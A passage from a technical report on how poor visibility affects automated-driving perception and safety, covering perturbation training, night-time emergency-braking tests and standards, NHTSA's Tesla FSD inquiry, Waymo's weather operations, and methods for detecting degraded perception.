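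The correlations may also be too low. Chance strongly affects the result of a single drive, whereas Schreier and colleagues averaged over 36 routes when they found correlations of around 0.9 between detection scores and collisions in simulation. The experimenters also skipped weaker levels once the car had succeeded, which left out many easy cases that a recording would probably have predicted correctly. These results suggest that a recording can help a team choose which perturbations to try first, but that a small open-loop effect does not justify skipping the drive.

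### Training on perturbed images, then driving in real weather

The study's most encouraging result comes from its last experiment. Lambertenghi and colleagues made one perturbed copy of every training image, choosing the type and strength at random, and trained the camera network on the originals and copies together. They then drove the original and retrained networks alternately along the full street, with real disturbances instead of synthetic ones. Each network drove three times in each condition:

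| Condition | Original network: runs finished | Retrained network: runs finished |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Wet road | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mud on the windscreen | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Low sun | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Raindrops | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The original network failed 11 of the 12 drives in difficult conditions, and the retrained one failed none. That difference is too large to be plausibly due to chance. In normal conditions, the retrained network stayed slightly closer to the usual path than the original and steered more smoothly. In the earlier simulator study by Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco, by contrast, retraining made the car weave more in clear air.

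The perturbations helped even though many of them, such as zigzag lines and false colours, look like nothing a windscreen camera would normally record. Training on them may make the network less dependent on any one texture or colour, which would also help when a wet road reflects the sky.

The original network completed its route with the strongest synthetic raindrops, but with real raindrops it covered only 35 to 61% of the street. The real-raindrop test used a longer route, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, a developer who relied on the synthetic test would have wrongly concluded that raindrops were harmless, even though that test also used a real car on a real street. For glare, the synthetic and real tests agreed.

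Twelve successes are too few to show that the retrained network is reliable. If it failed on one drive in five, it would still finish all twelve about 7% of the time. The evidence for any single condition is weaker, because a network that failed on a third of its drives would finish all three about 30% of the time.

Like that simulator study, this one had no comparison network given the same amount of extra training on clean images. The amount of extra training probably explains little of the result, since the original network already drove well in normal conditions and failed only when the view changed.

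It is unclear how far the result applies beyond this street. Both networks had trained on the same street, although the parked cars changed from day to day. Neither drove at night, in fog or at more than 20 km/h. The networks were also very simple by current standards. A large modern model might have less to gain, or might already have learned from similar images.

The experiment shows that training on synthetic damage can improve driving in real bad conditions, which the simulator studies could only suggest. It doesn't measure carry-over in the strict sense, because the network has no separate perception output and the study reports no open-loop scores for the retrained network.

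### Braking for pedestrians in the dark

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) applies the brakes when a car's sensors detect an imminent collision and the driver has not reacted. Track tests of AEB are closed-loop tests of the whole chain from sensor to brakes, and the result is whether the car hits a dummy. Testers keep the dummy's position and the car's speed the same in each run, so they can change only the lighting and measure its effect.

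*Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark* describes how the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, tested eight small SUVs from eight manufacturers. Each car went through the institute's standard pedestrian test in full darkness, once with high-beam headlights and once with low beams, on a covered track so that weather would not affect the results. The crash avoidance systems worked less well than in daylight, and some did much better than others, but no type of sensor stood out. With only eight cars, the test could easily have missed a moderate advantage for one type.

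IIHS then introduced a regular night-time rating. In the crossing test, the dummy crosses the road in front of a car travelling at 12 or 25 mph (19 or 40 km/h). In the parallel test, the dummy is in line with the traffic, and the car approaches at 25 or 37 mph (40 or 60 km/h). Cars are rated superior, advanced, basic or no credit. Those rated superior in 2022 included the Ford Mustang Mach-E, Nissan Pathfinder and Toyota Camry.

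The results for cars rated advanced are the most useful here because they depended on the headlights. According to IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake*, most of these cars avoided the dummy in both crossing tests and the slower parallel test when they used high beams. With low beams, most struggled in the same tests. At 37 mph in the parallel test, none avoided the dummy. Cars that got no credit barely slowed in several of the tests with either beam.

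Switching from low to high beams is a nearly ideal test of whether better perception improves control. It gives the camera a better view but leaves the software, brakes and processing delay unchanged, so any improvement in braking must come from better sensing. The IIHS ratings are therefore good evidence that giving a real car's sensors a better view in the dark can prevent a collision. They don't show how much the sensing improved, because IIHS reported whether the car hit the dummy, not how far away the dummy was when the car first detected it.

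The failure at 37 mph fits the stopping-distance calculation. With half a second of delay and firm braking, a car needs about 5 metres to stop from 12 mph, 16 from 25 mph and 31 from 37 mph. High beams might extend detection range from, say, 12 to 25 metres, which would prevent the collision at 25 mph but not at 37. A deliberate delay in braking could also cause the failure. Manufacturers often delay emergency braking to give the driver a chance to react and to avoid braking for false alarms, and a system that waits too long will hit the dummy no matter how early it detected it.

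IIHS warns in *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* that clothing meant to make pedestrians and road workers more visible to drivers may make them harder for some systems to recognise. A detector trained on ordinary pedestrians may fail on someone in reflective clothing, even though the image has plenty of contrast. Brightness and contrast are therefore incomplete measures of how easy a night scene is for a detector.

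### The US standard for emergency braking

In 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) adopted Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127, which requires new cars and light trucks of up to 4,536 kilograms to have automatic emergency braking that avoids hitting a vehicle ahead or a pedestrian in a set of track tests. The pedestrian tests take place in both daylight and darkness. NHTSA included darkness because 77% of pedestrian deaths happen in the dark, according to its final rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*. The agency estimates that the standard would save at least 362 lives and prevent or reduce 24,321 injuries a year.

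The standard defines ambient light as the light at the test surface, excluding any from the car being tested (eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations). A dark test therefore depends heavily on the car's own headlights, and a manufacturer could pass it by improving either the lights or the sensors. The standard also tests for unnecessary braking, which stops a manufacturer from passing the pedestrian tests with a system that brakes for almost anything.

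NHTSA tested five production cars to see whether the requirements were achievable. Automotive Testing Technology International, a trade magazine, reports that a 2023 Toyota Corolla Hybrid passed every pedestrian test at the highest required speed. The other four each failed at least one night test with low beams. The Corolla's result shows that a manufacturer can meet the standard with equipment already on sale, but the rest of the industry may not be able to do so easily, particularly since the Corolla was the smallest and lightest of the five.

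The required speeds leave little room for late detection. Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, reports that systems must intervene for pedestrians at up to 45 mph, which is easier than avoiding contact. A car at that speed needs about 44 metres to stop under the same assumptions as before, nearly three times as far as at 25 mph.

The standard is in force, but the 2024 rule gave most manufacturers until September 2029 to comply. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving that deadline to September 2031, and the deadline for small manufacturers from 2030 to 2032. The change isn't final, as the public has 60 days to comment after the proposal appears in the Federal Register.

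NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* attributes the extension to preliminary tests of 2025 models, which found that current systems have trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The agency's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". In 2024, the agency had argued that emergency braking was mature enough to mandate, because many 2019 and 2020 models had repeatedly avoided the dummy at speeds above those in its existing test procedures. Both statements can be true, since a car may avoid the dummy in many runs but not reliably enough for a legal standard.

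The campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the extension an "unnecessary delay" in its *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026). It considers the delay inconsistent with the government's push to approve driverless cars faster, since they also depend on automatic braking. The comparison has some force, but a driverless taxi can carry several expensive sensors and stay within a chosen operational design domain, whereas the standard has to work for even the cheapest cars on any road.

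The harm from the delay depends on what manufacturers would do without a deadline. The Corolla's result suggests some could comply much sooner. Consumer ratings can also put pressure on the others, but NHTSA (2025) has postponed planned changes to the driver-assistance tests in its rating programme until the 2027 model year.

### Euro NCAP adds harder conditions

Euro NCAP, the European car safety-rating programme, has tested pedestrian braking at night for years, but mostly in easier conditions. Driving Vision News, a vehicle-lighting trade publication, describes earlier tests in which cars used low beams on a road with street lights, at up to 60 km/h. Only one night test had no street lights, and it allowed high beams. A car could therefore do well without having to detect a pedestrian by low beams alone, the condition that four of the five cars failed in NHTSA's tests.

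Euro NCAP's 2026 assessment is meant to reward systems that work outside ideal test conditions. *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment* (Palao, Schram and colleagues) describes how it widens the range of scenarios and adds "robustness layers", variations that represent the uncertainties of real roads. The current protocol, *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions* (Euro NCAP, July 2026), combines predictions of a car's performance with track tests to verify them. The assessment can therefore cover many more conditions than the testers could drive themselves, provided the tests they choose reveal inaccurate predictions.

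In some of the layers, ordinary street furniture hides the pedestrian. In one test in Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026), an adult dummy starts 4 metres from the car's centre line and walks towards it, passing an electrical cabinet or a rubbish bin centred 2.5 metres from that line. Another version uses a street-light pole 23 centimetres wide. The car may detect the pedestrian, lose sight of them behind the obstacle and have to detect them again.

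At 1.4 metres per second, the dummy takes about 1.5 seconds to walk from the middle of the cabinet to the point of impact. In that time, a car at 40 km/h covers about 16 metres, almost exactly its stopping distance. A system that keeps tracking the pedestrian while the cabinet blocks the view can start braking early, but one that treats the reappearing pedestrian as new and waits several frames to confirm the detection will probably brake too late to stop.

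## What does the record on public roads show?

Cars on public roads meet fog, dust and low sun at full speed, conditions that track tests mostly leave out, but nobody repeats the drive with everything else held constant. The two most informative records are American. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes, while a human driver must watch the road and take over when necessary. Waymo's taxis carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. FSD's record consists mainly of crashes that a regulator is investigating, and Waymo's of its own account of how it prepares for bad weather and of days when it stopped service. Neither company appears to have published how many miles its cars drive in fog, glare or darkness, so neither record gives a crash rate for poor visibility.

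### From four crashes to nine

NHTSA learns of such crashes mainly through its Standing General Order, which since 2021 has required companies to report certain crashes that happen while automation is in use or shortly afterwards. By October 2024 it had four reports of Teslas that crashed after entering an area of reduced visibility with FSD engaged. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) attributes the poor visibility to sun glare, fog and airborne dust. One crash killed a pedestrian and another injured someone. The agency opened a preliminary evaluation of about 2.4 million vehicles.

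The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023 on an Arizona highway between Flagstaff and Phoenix. A 71-year-old woman had got out of her car to help direct traffic after an earlier accident when a Model Y with FSD engaged hit her at high speed. Sun glare was affecting visibility. These details come from IT之家's *特斯拉就首例FSD行人致命事故达成和解，NHTSA调查持续深入* (2026), a Chinese news report on the settlement her family later reached.

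On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded its inquiry to an engineering analysis (EA26002). According to Just Auto, the agency must take this step before it can pursue a recall. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, and six more recent incidents that may be related. The inquiry now covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, partly because it includes newer model years. Two of the nine crashes became known through Tesla rather than crash reports or the news, which suggests the public reports were incomplete.

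The alleged defect also changed. In 2024 it was a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility, and in 2026 it became a failure to detect that poor visibility had degraded the system and to warn the driver. The new wording suits a supervised system better, because FSD need not be dangerous even if it can't drive in dense fog, as long as the driver finds out in time.

### A warning that comes too late

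When Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021 and rely on cameras alone, it added software to detect when the cameras' view had deteriorated. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, this software either missed common conditions that impaired the cameras or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

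A warning to a human has to come much earlier than a detection that triggers the car's own brakes. Suppose that a driver needs 2.5 seconds to look up, understand the situation and brake, while the car needs half a second. With firm braking on a dry road, the distances are as follows:

| Speed | Car brakes by itself | Driver brakes after a warning | Latest useful warning before reaching the obstacle |
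|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 23 m | 51 m | 3.7 s |
| 72 km/h | 43 m | 83 m | 4.2 s |
| 90 km/h | 65 m | 115 m | 4.6 s |
| 110 km/h | 93 m | 154 m | 5.0 s |

In the moderate fog of the earlier examples, visibility is about 100 metres, so at 90 km/h or more, a driver who is looking away needs the warning before the obstacle is visible. The software therefore has to react to the fog itself.

These crashes are the clearest evidence from public roads that degraded images can lead to collisions. They differ from the Tempe crash, in which the sensors detected the pedestrian in ample time but the later stages of the software did not respond in time. A better detector might have prevented the crashes in which FSD never detected the vehicle ahead, and steadier tracking might have prevented those in which it detected the vehicle and then lost it. But NHTSA has not published the speeds or the distances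 at which the obstacles could have been detected, so outsiders can't work out how many of the nine cars would have stopped in time with a longer detection range.

### What Tesla changed

Tesla submitted its report on the fatal crash on 27 June 2024, seven months after it happened, and began work on an update to the degradation software the next day. According to NHTSA, Tesla's analysis found that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. This is the closest thing to a public estimate of the update's effect on the road, but it is a weak one, because an earlier alert would count as an effect even if the car still crashed. Taken at face value, the estimate implies that the update would have made no difference to the other six crashes.

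In an April 2025 earnings call, Tesla described a "direct photon-counting" capability, which it said eliminates the degradation that glare causes. The phrase probably means that the network receives the sensor's raw readings instead of a processed picture. This could help with moderate glare by preserving differences in brightness that ordinary processing flattens. It would help less in fog and could not recover detail from fully saturated pixels.

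In 2024, Tesla also changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). Tesla's reasons are not public. Drivers can learn to ignore a loud alarm that often sounds for harmless glare, so a milder alert isn't necessarily a mistake. However, the drivers who most need the warning are those looking away from the screen, and they can miss an alert that makes no sound.

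In December 2024 another release improved how the car cleans blocked cameras. When NHTSA opened the engineering analysis, it still didn't know when Tesla had deployed the degradation update or which cars had it. Because several changes reached different cars at different times, even a clear fall in crashes would be hard to attribute to any one of them.

### The questions of July 2026

In several of the 24 numbered questions in its information request of 2 July 2026, NHTSA asks for the measurements that research on carry-over lacks. For each sensing strategy FSD has used since 2020, it wants the greatest distance at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, and the fog density or visibility where Tesla knows it. Anyone with those distances and the car's speed could apply the stopping condition from earlier in the report.

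Tesla also has to say how long the system takes to recognise an obscured view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and whether the car slows down before it hands over control. For each crash, Tesla has to give the software version, the impact speed, the time since the last visibility alert and an assessment of whether photon counting would have improved detection. For each relevant software change, it has to give the expected reduction in crash rate and any actual reduction.

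The agency also asks what Tesla has done since April 2023 to reduce unnecessary braking related to poor visibility, and whether those changes made the system miss more real hazards. The same trade-off led Uber to suppress emergency braking in its test cars.

One question refers to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. The title is suggestive, but the contents are not public, so the document can't settle whether cameras are enough.

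The crash reports suggest that some drivers may not have known that conditions had exceeded FSD's abilities, so the request also quotes fifteen public statements and asks Tesla whether each is accurate. In one, Tesla says "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, its chief executive, Elon Musk, says "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". A driver who believes these claims has less reason to slow down or pay closer attention when fog appears.

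The request defines reduced visibility as conditions that the car cannot clear and that keep the system from properly classifying objects or the path ahead. It adds that wipers may clear ordinary rain and headlights may clear darkness. The inquiry therefore concerns glare, fog and dust much more than night driving, although the braking tests on tracks found that many production cars fail in darkness alone. The definition also excludes foggy drives that FSD handles well, so the resulting list of crashes cannot be used to calculate a success rate in fog.

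### Tesla's answers and the status of the inquiry

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. A week earlier, it asked for more time on eight questions, and NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended their deadline to 23 September. The eight include questions about the details of individual crashes, the tests of photon counting, the material on "Radar Saves Us" and the effect of each software change on the crash rate.

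The public may never see most of Tesla's answers to NHTSA. During the preliminary evaluation, Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) asked the agency to keep the marked parts of the company's first response secret permanently. It argued that competitors could use them to improve their own technology and that "nefarious actors" could use them to smear the brand. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) made the same kind of request for a presentation on photon counting. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records another answer from that summer that has no public version. Protecting trade secrets is a fair reason to withhold software designs, but a much weaker one to withhold the distance at which a car can detect a stopped vehicle in fog, since other people on the road bear part of the risk.

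The engineering analysis appears to still be open in December 2026 and has not led to a recall so far. IT之家 points out that two recalls followed the last time the agency upgraded a Tesla inquiry to this stage. If the agency requires a remedy, the alleged defect suggests that it would address how FSD detects degraded visibility and warns the driver, and it might not change how well FSD drives in fog.

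### How Waymo prepares for bad weather

Waymo's cars have no human driver to warn, so they must either handle a condition or avoid it. Waymo says in *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) that its cars already drive in rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures, and describes how it is preparing them for snow.

To collect examples, Waymo has driven tens of thousands of miles in snowy conditions in places such as upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra Nevada. It distinguishes light dustings from whiteouts, and snow-covered roads from slush and patches of ice. It then adapts a single driving system for all its cities instead of building a separate one for snow. The cars combine cameras, lidar and radar, and use heating elements and automatic cleaning to keep the sensors clear. Their software identifies snow, slush and ice on the road, and reduces speed, acceleration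 and braking when it detects less grip.

Waymo tests its driving system on public roads, on closed courses and in simulation. A closed course lets it repeat dangerous events such as losing traction on ice, and simulation covers rare ones, such as the snow that fell on New Orleans in early 2025. Before opening the service, Waymo sets guidelines for when the cars may operate in local conditions.

The record on public roads covers more of the driving loop than a perception benchmark does. A car can need about four times as much distance to brake on snow as on a dry road, so a planner that slows down may prevent more crashes than a detector with slightly longer range. Waymo's cars also share weather information with the rest of the fleet in a city, so a car could slow down before fog or ice is within range of its own sensors, which no camera improvement would make possible.

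However, the account is a company's description of its method, with no test results, visibility limits, detection ranges or crash figures. It also omits how many of the snowy miles were driven without a person ready to take over. Even 90,000 miles of snow driving would equal less than 0.1 per cent of the 100 million driverless miles that Waymo reports overall. Waymo's published comparisons with human drivers report crashes by severity, type and city, but there does not appear to be a breakdown by light or weather. The overall crash rate could therefore be good even if the rate in fog were poor, because foggy miles would barely affect the average.

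### The storm of November 2026

On 18 November 2026, Waymo suspended its service in the San Francisco Bay Area. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026) attributes the decision to heavy rain and localised flooding.

The two causes call for different remedies. Better perception might help in heavy rain, which degrades the sensors' view. Flooding is dangerous even in perfect visibility, because a camera or lidar can record the water's surface without measuring its depth, and a few centimetres over a road can look much the same as half a metre in a dip. A car therefore has to recognise standing water, treat its depth as unknown and find another route, preferably before it reaches the water. Reports from other cars or a list of closed roads may help more than a clearer image would.

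Waymo may have suspended service because of the rain, the water, the risk of stranding passengers or some combination of these, so the suspension is poor evidence that the cars couldn't see. It does show that the operational design domain of a system said to drive in rain excludes some storms in practice. Suspending service is a sensible safety measure, but it leaves the record with no driverless passenger trips from the hours that would be most useful for studying visibility.

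### Comparing automated and human crashes

The best-known comparison by light and weather is Abdel-Aty and Ding's *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (2024). It found that automated vehicles generally did better than human drivers in similar situations. The main exceptions were at dawn or dusk, when their odds of a crash were 5.25 times those of human drivers, and in turns, where their odds were about twice as high.

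The result for dawn and dusk is hard to interpret because the study compares crashes with other crashes and doesn't account for how many miles each group of vehicles drove in each condition. If 4% of human drivers' crashes happened at dawn or dusk, odds 5.25 times as high would mean that about 18% of the automated vehicles' crashes did. The difference could arise because automated cars handle low sun or rapidly changing light worse than people do, because their operators send out relatively more of them at those hours, or because they crash less than people do at noon.

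An automated car can have a large share of its crashes at dusk because it drives well in daylight. Suppose that it is exactly as safe as a human driver at dusk and has a fifth as many crashes in daylight. Dusk would account for a much larger share of its crashes than of the human's, although the car would be at least as safe at every hour. Further improving its daytime driving would make that share even larger.

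Pausing the service distorts comparisons in the other direction. Suppose human drivers have 3 crashes per million miles in ordinary weather and 9 in storms, and drive 5% of their miles in storms. Their average is 3.3. An equally skilled driverless service that stops in every storm would average 3.0 and appear 9% safer. For a fair comparison, the human figure should leave out the hours and places in which the service was suspended.

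### What a supervising driver hides

With FSD, a perception failure leads to a crash only if the driver also fails to prevent it. Suppose FSD misses an obstacle in fog 100 times and drivers prevent a crash in 95 of those cases, which leaves five crashes. A better detector then halves the misses to 50. If drivers come to trust the system and catch only 90% of its mistakes, the crash record still shows five crashes, even though the car's own driving has improved a good deal.

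Whether drivers relax in this way depends partly on how the company presents the system. Topka (2025), who directs NHTSA's defects office, told Tesla that the agency was concerned a new function would promote FSD to drowsy drivers, although the manual requires drivers to stay attentive. A drowsy driver is less able to take over when the cameras fail. Many attentive drivers, on the other hand, probably take over as soon as they see thick fog. In that case, FSD would have few crashes in fog because it drives few miles in it.

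Waymo's passengers don't provide this protection, so more of the system's mistakes can show up as crashes or awkward stops. But its record also depends on where and when the company chooses to operate, as well as how well the cars drive. Comparing the two companies' crash counts would therefore mix differences in drivers, sensors, roads and weather, and couldn't establish whether lidar makes driving in fog safer.

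### Uneven reporting

Even the count of crashes is uncertain. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from consistently identifying crashes with FSD engaged, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting. In a separate audit, NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) found numerous Tesla reports submitted several months or more after the crashes. An analyst comparing the latest two quarters could mistake late reporting for an improvement in safety.

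Companies and regulators also use different time windows to decide whether a crash involved the driving system. Tesla counts a crash as involving FSD only if the system was active at impact or within the previous five seconds. The July request uses 15 seconds, and the Standing General Order uses 30. If a driver notices a hazard late, takes over and crashes six seconds afterwards, the regulator's data would include the crash but Tesla's would not. The office of US Senator Markey calls Tesla's five-second window misleading. It also objects that Tesla compares its cars with the whole US fleet, which is older and has fewer modern safety features.

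The reporting rules also differ, because operators of driverless cars must report many minor collisions that a manufacturer of driver assistance need not. A taxi company can also inspect its own vehicles every day. Waymo could therefore report more crashes per mile than Tesla even if Waymo's cars were much safer.

Crashes are also hard to classify when public reports leave out the cause. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two fatal crashes in which Teslas with driver assistance engaged were standing still in live traffic lanes. Tesla redacted the reasons from the public reports, so readers cannot tell whether the cause was glare, a phantom obstacle or a fault unrelated to perception. A count of visibility-related crashes could miss relevant cases if it excludes such crashes, but including them would be guesswork.

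### Linking an update to fewer crashes

To measure carry-over on public roads, an analyst would need to know how an update changed detection range and compare crash rates with and without the update in the same conditions. In its July request, NHTSA asked Tesla for detection distances, software versions in crashes, and monthly mileage for each vehicle model and driving mode. But it didn't ask Tesla to separate the mileage by weather, light or software version. NHTSA could therefore use the answers to calculate an overall crash rate for FSD, but not its crash rate in glare or the effect of photon counting on that rate.

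Tesla could supply the missing mileage more easily for glare than for fog, and more easily for fog than for dust. The time, the place and the car's heading determine where the sun is relative to the front camera, so trip records could show how often each car drove towards a low sun. Tesla could then use cloud data to exclude overcast trips. Fog is harder because it can fill one valley and leave the next one clear, and the nearest weather station may be many kilometres away.

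Crashes would probably be too rare to show quickly whether an update helped. If an update halved the expected number of crashes over a given amount of driving from nine to 4.5, there would still be five or more almost half the time. Drivers intervene far more often than they crash, and Tesla could compare how often they took over at similar speeds and sun angles with and without the update. Some would take over only because the glare bothered their own eyes, so the analysis would also need the camera recordings to check whether FSD had missed anything.

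## How can a car tell that it cannot see well enough?

A car that detects less in fog can still drive safely if it slows down, but its software first needs evidence that detection has worsened. The detector's own output provides poor evidence of this. A detector that misses a lorry outputs nothing, just as it would on an empty road, so "a miss leaves no trace at run time" (*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, 2026). Detectors attach a confidence score to each box they draw, but a missed vehicle has no box to score, as Li, Cao and colleagues point out in *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather* (2026). The scores that exist can also mislead. In one of that paper's night scenes, a detector labelled a train as a bus with a confidence of 0.999.

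### Confidence in unfamiliar weather

Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors only on clear daytime images and then tested them in real fog, rain, snow and darkness. They measured calibration as well as mAP. A detector is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the boxes with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts boxes into bins by confidence and averages the mismatch:

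ECE = Σ (n/N) · |accuracy − confidence|

Here n is the number of boxes in a bin and N is the total number of boxes.

| Detector | mAP, clear day | mAP, night | ECE, clear day | ECE, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11m | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| DETR | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.58 |

At night YOLO11m lost more than half its mAP, yet its calibration error fell slightly, because calibration error is calculated only from the boxes a detector draws. Suppose a detector finds 80 of 100 vehicles by day and 40 at night, gives every box a confidence of 0.9, and is right about 90% of its boxes in both cases. Its calibration error is zero both times, although it misses three times as many vehicles at night. Good calibration therefore helps a planner decide how much to trust each detected object, but it does not show whether the detector has missed any.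 The other two detectors were badly calibrated even in clear weather, so their confidence scores are unreliable in any conditions.

### Measuring the image and the echoes

Software can instead examine the sensor data directly. Guo and Song's repair method, for example, compares each image with the last clean one. It flagged about 67% of the image in fog and 33% when dirt covered part of the lens, so the size of the flagged area helps identify the cause. It didn't flag rain, because rain streaks leave most local texture intact.

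Comparing an image with a recent one works best when the image degrades suddenly. If fog thickens slowly, each new image may keep most of the previous image's texture. The software would then accept it as the new clean reference, so the reference would grow foggier along with the view.

An absolute measure avoids this problem, but the choice of measure matters. *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* (2026) converted five standard strengths of synthetic fog into visibility distances. Estimates based on how much contrast the images retained fell from 110 metres in the weakest fog to 55 in the strongest. A simpler measure, the overall spread of brightness in the image, gave 128 metres in the weakest fog and 152 in the strongest. This estimate was higher in the strongest fog because uneven synthetic haze adds variations in brightness.

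The same study found that the five standard strengths are too mild to test a warning system. The accuracy of vision-language models changed by only 2.2 percentage points across them, compared with 55.4 points across a wider range of physically modelled fog. A team that used only the standard strengths could conclude that its warning system works without testing it in conditions where perception fails.

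The attenuation coefficient b is the most useful quantity to measure. A pair of cameras can measure distance, so software can follow an object as the car approaches it and compare the object's contrast at two distances. If the contrast is 0.10 at 60 metres and 0.25 at 30 metres, b is ln(0.25/0.10)/30, or about 0.03 per metre, as in moderate fog.

*Estimating Fog Parameters from a Sequence of Stereo Images* notes that two earlier methods underestimate b when they overestimate the fog's glow. This is dangerous because the car then overestimates how far it can see. If b is really 0.06 and the software calculates 0.045, a detector that needs 22% of the clear-air contrast appears to have a range of 34 metres instead of 25. With the delay and braking of the earlier fog example, the car would calculate a safe speed of 62 km/h when the true limit is 53.

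Software can detect poor visibility by counting a lidar's missing distant echoes and the false ones close to the sensor. But echoes can also be missing when visibility is good, because a pulse aimed at the sky never returns and a wet road reflects much of each pulse away from the car. The software therefore needs to compare the echoes with those the same surroundings would produce in clear, dry weather.

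### Disagreement among detectors

A car could also run several detectors at once and treat disagreement between them as a possible warning. Vassilev and colleagues ran their five detectors on a simulated approach to a stop sign, first in 972 combinations of weather and obstruction, then in 1,056 harsher ones. At each distance they calculated the mean and standard deviation of the five confidence scores. They considered perception safe if the mean reached 0.75 before the car came within its stopping distance (25.55 metres at 30 mph) and stayed above that level.

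In clear conditions, the mean rose steadily as the car approached, and the detectors increasingly agreed. On a rainy night, with an ambulance partly hiding the sign, the mean rose to 0.68 at about 17 metres, fell to 0.55 at 14 metres and passed 0.75 only at about 12.5 metres. The detectors disagreed strongly between 26 and 11 metres from the sign, which was a real warning but came too late for a comfortable stop.

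The method can also miss failures that all the detectors share. If one detector gives a score of 0.9 and the other four find nothing, the standard deviation is 0.36. It is zero if all five give 0.9, but also if all five find nothing. In one clear-weather test with an altered sign, the mean score fell from 0.65 to 0.15 as the car approached, and the detectors agreed more closely as they became wrong. Shared failures are likely in fog, which lowers contrast for every detector that uses the same camera. These five had also trained on the same image collection.

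A missed object may still affect a detector's internal values. *TRIM* (2026) tracks statistical summaries of these values over successive lidar scans and trains a separate model to identify when the detector is missing something. It identified failures better than a comparable monitor that used a single scan. *LFA* (2026) applies a related idea to camera detectors. Both are promising because they can respond to a miss even when the detector outputs no box. However, these monitors are trained on past failures, so they may fail in weather absent from their training data.

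### Mapping a detector's limits in advance

A developer can also map, before a drive, which conditions a detector can handle. The car then has to measure the current weather and look up whether the detector is good enough for it. Li and colleagues built a system called ALONSO to make such maps. They took 7,481 labelled street images and added fog, low light, rain, falling snow or snow on the ground, at nine strengths from 0 to 1. The value of b for their fog is 0.06 times the strength, so the middle setting matches the moderate fog of the earlier examples.

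A detector passes in a given condition if its F1 score is at least 0.65:

F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of correct detections, FP the number of false ones and FN the number of missed vehicles.

Three conditions at nine strengths give 729 combinations, too many to test every time a detector changes. ALONSO therefore fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that assumes similar conditions produce similar scores. For each untested combination, the model gives a probability p that the detector would pass. The total uncertainty is

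U = Σ p·(1 − p).

A combination with a p of 0.5 adds 0.25 to this total, while one with a p of 0.99 adds only 0.01. ALONSO next runs the test with the largest expected reduction in U, including the reduction from what the result would show about similar conditions. In one example, the expected reduction was 0.25 at the tested point and 1.28 elsewhere. Testing stops once the share of combinations still in doubt has been 10% or less for three checks in a row.

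This took an average of 69 tests. In 188 of 190 runs, the finished map misclassified at most 5% of the failing combinations and at most 5% of the passing ones. In the other two runs, the map wrongly passed one failing combination out of only six or thirteen.

Each detector needs its own map. YOLO11s had the best score of the three detectors tested in clear images, but it was the only one to fail, narrowly, in moderate fog with very low light. Using one detector's map for another was wrong 34.5% of the time, compared with 0.95% for a detector's own map.

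The maps are much less reliable for a new view. For a new image from a familiar drive, ALONSO predicts the limits from similar-looking images. It wrongly accepted 22% of the conditions in which the detector failed and wrongly rejected 31% of those in which the detector passed. Four tests on the new image reduced these errors to 16% and 27%, but such tests require the vehicles in the image to be labelled, and a car does not have those labels while driving. Li and colleagues leave open whether the maps are reliable in natural weather on a new route.

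An F1 requirement of 0.65 is also too loose to establish safety. A detector that makes no false detections can meet it while missing just over half the vehicles, and the score does not reflect how far away the missed vehicles are. A map of detection range would be more useful, because a planner could apply the stopping-distance condition to it.

### Do vision-language models recognise what they cannot observe?

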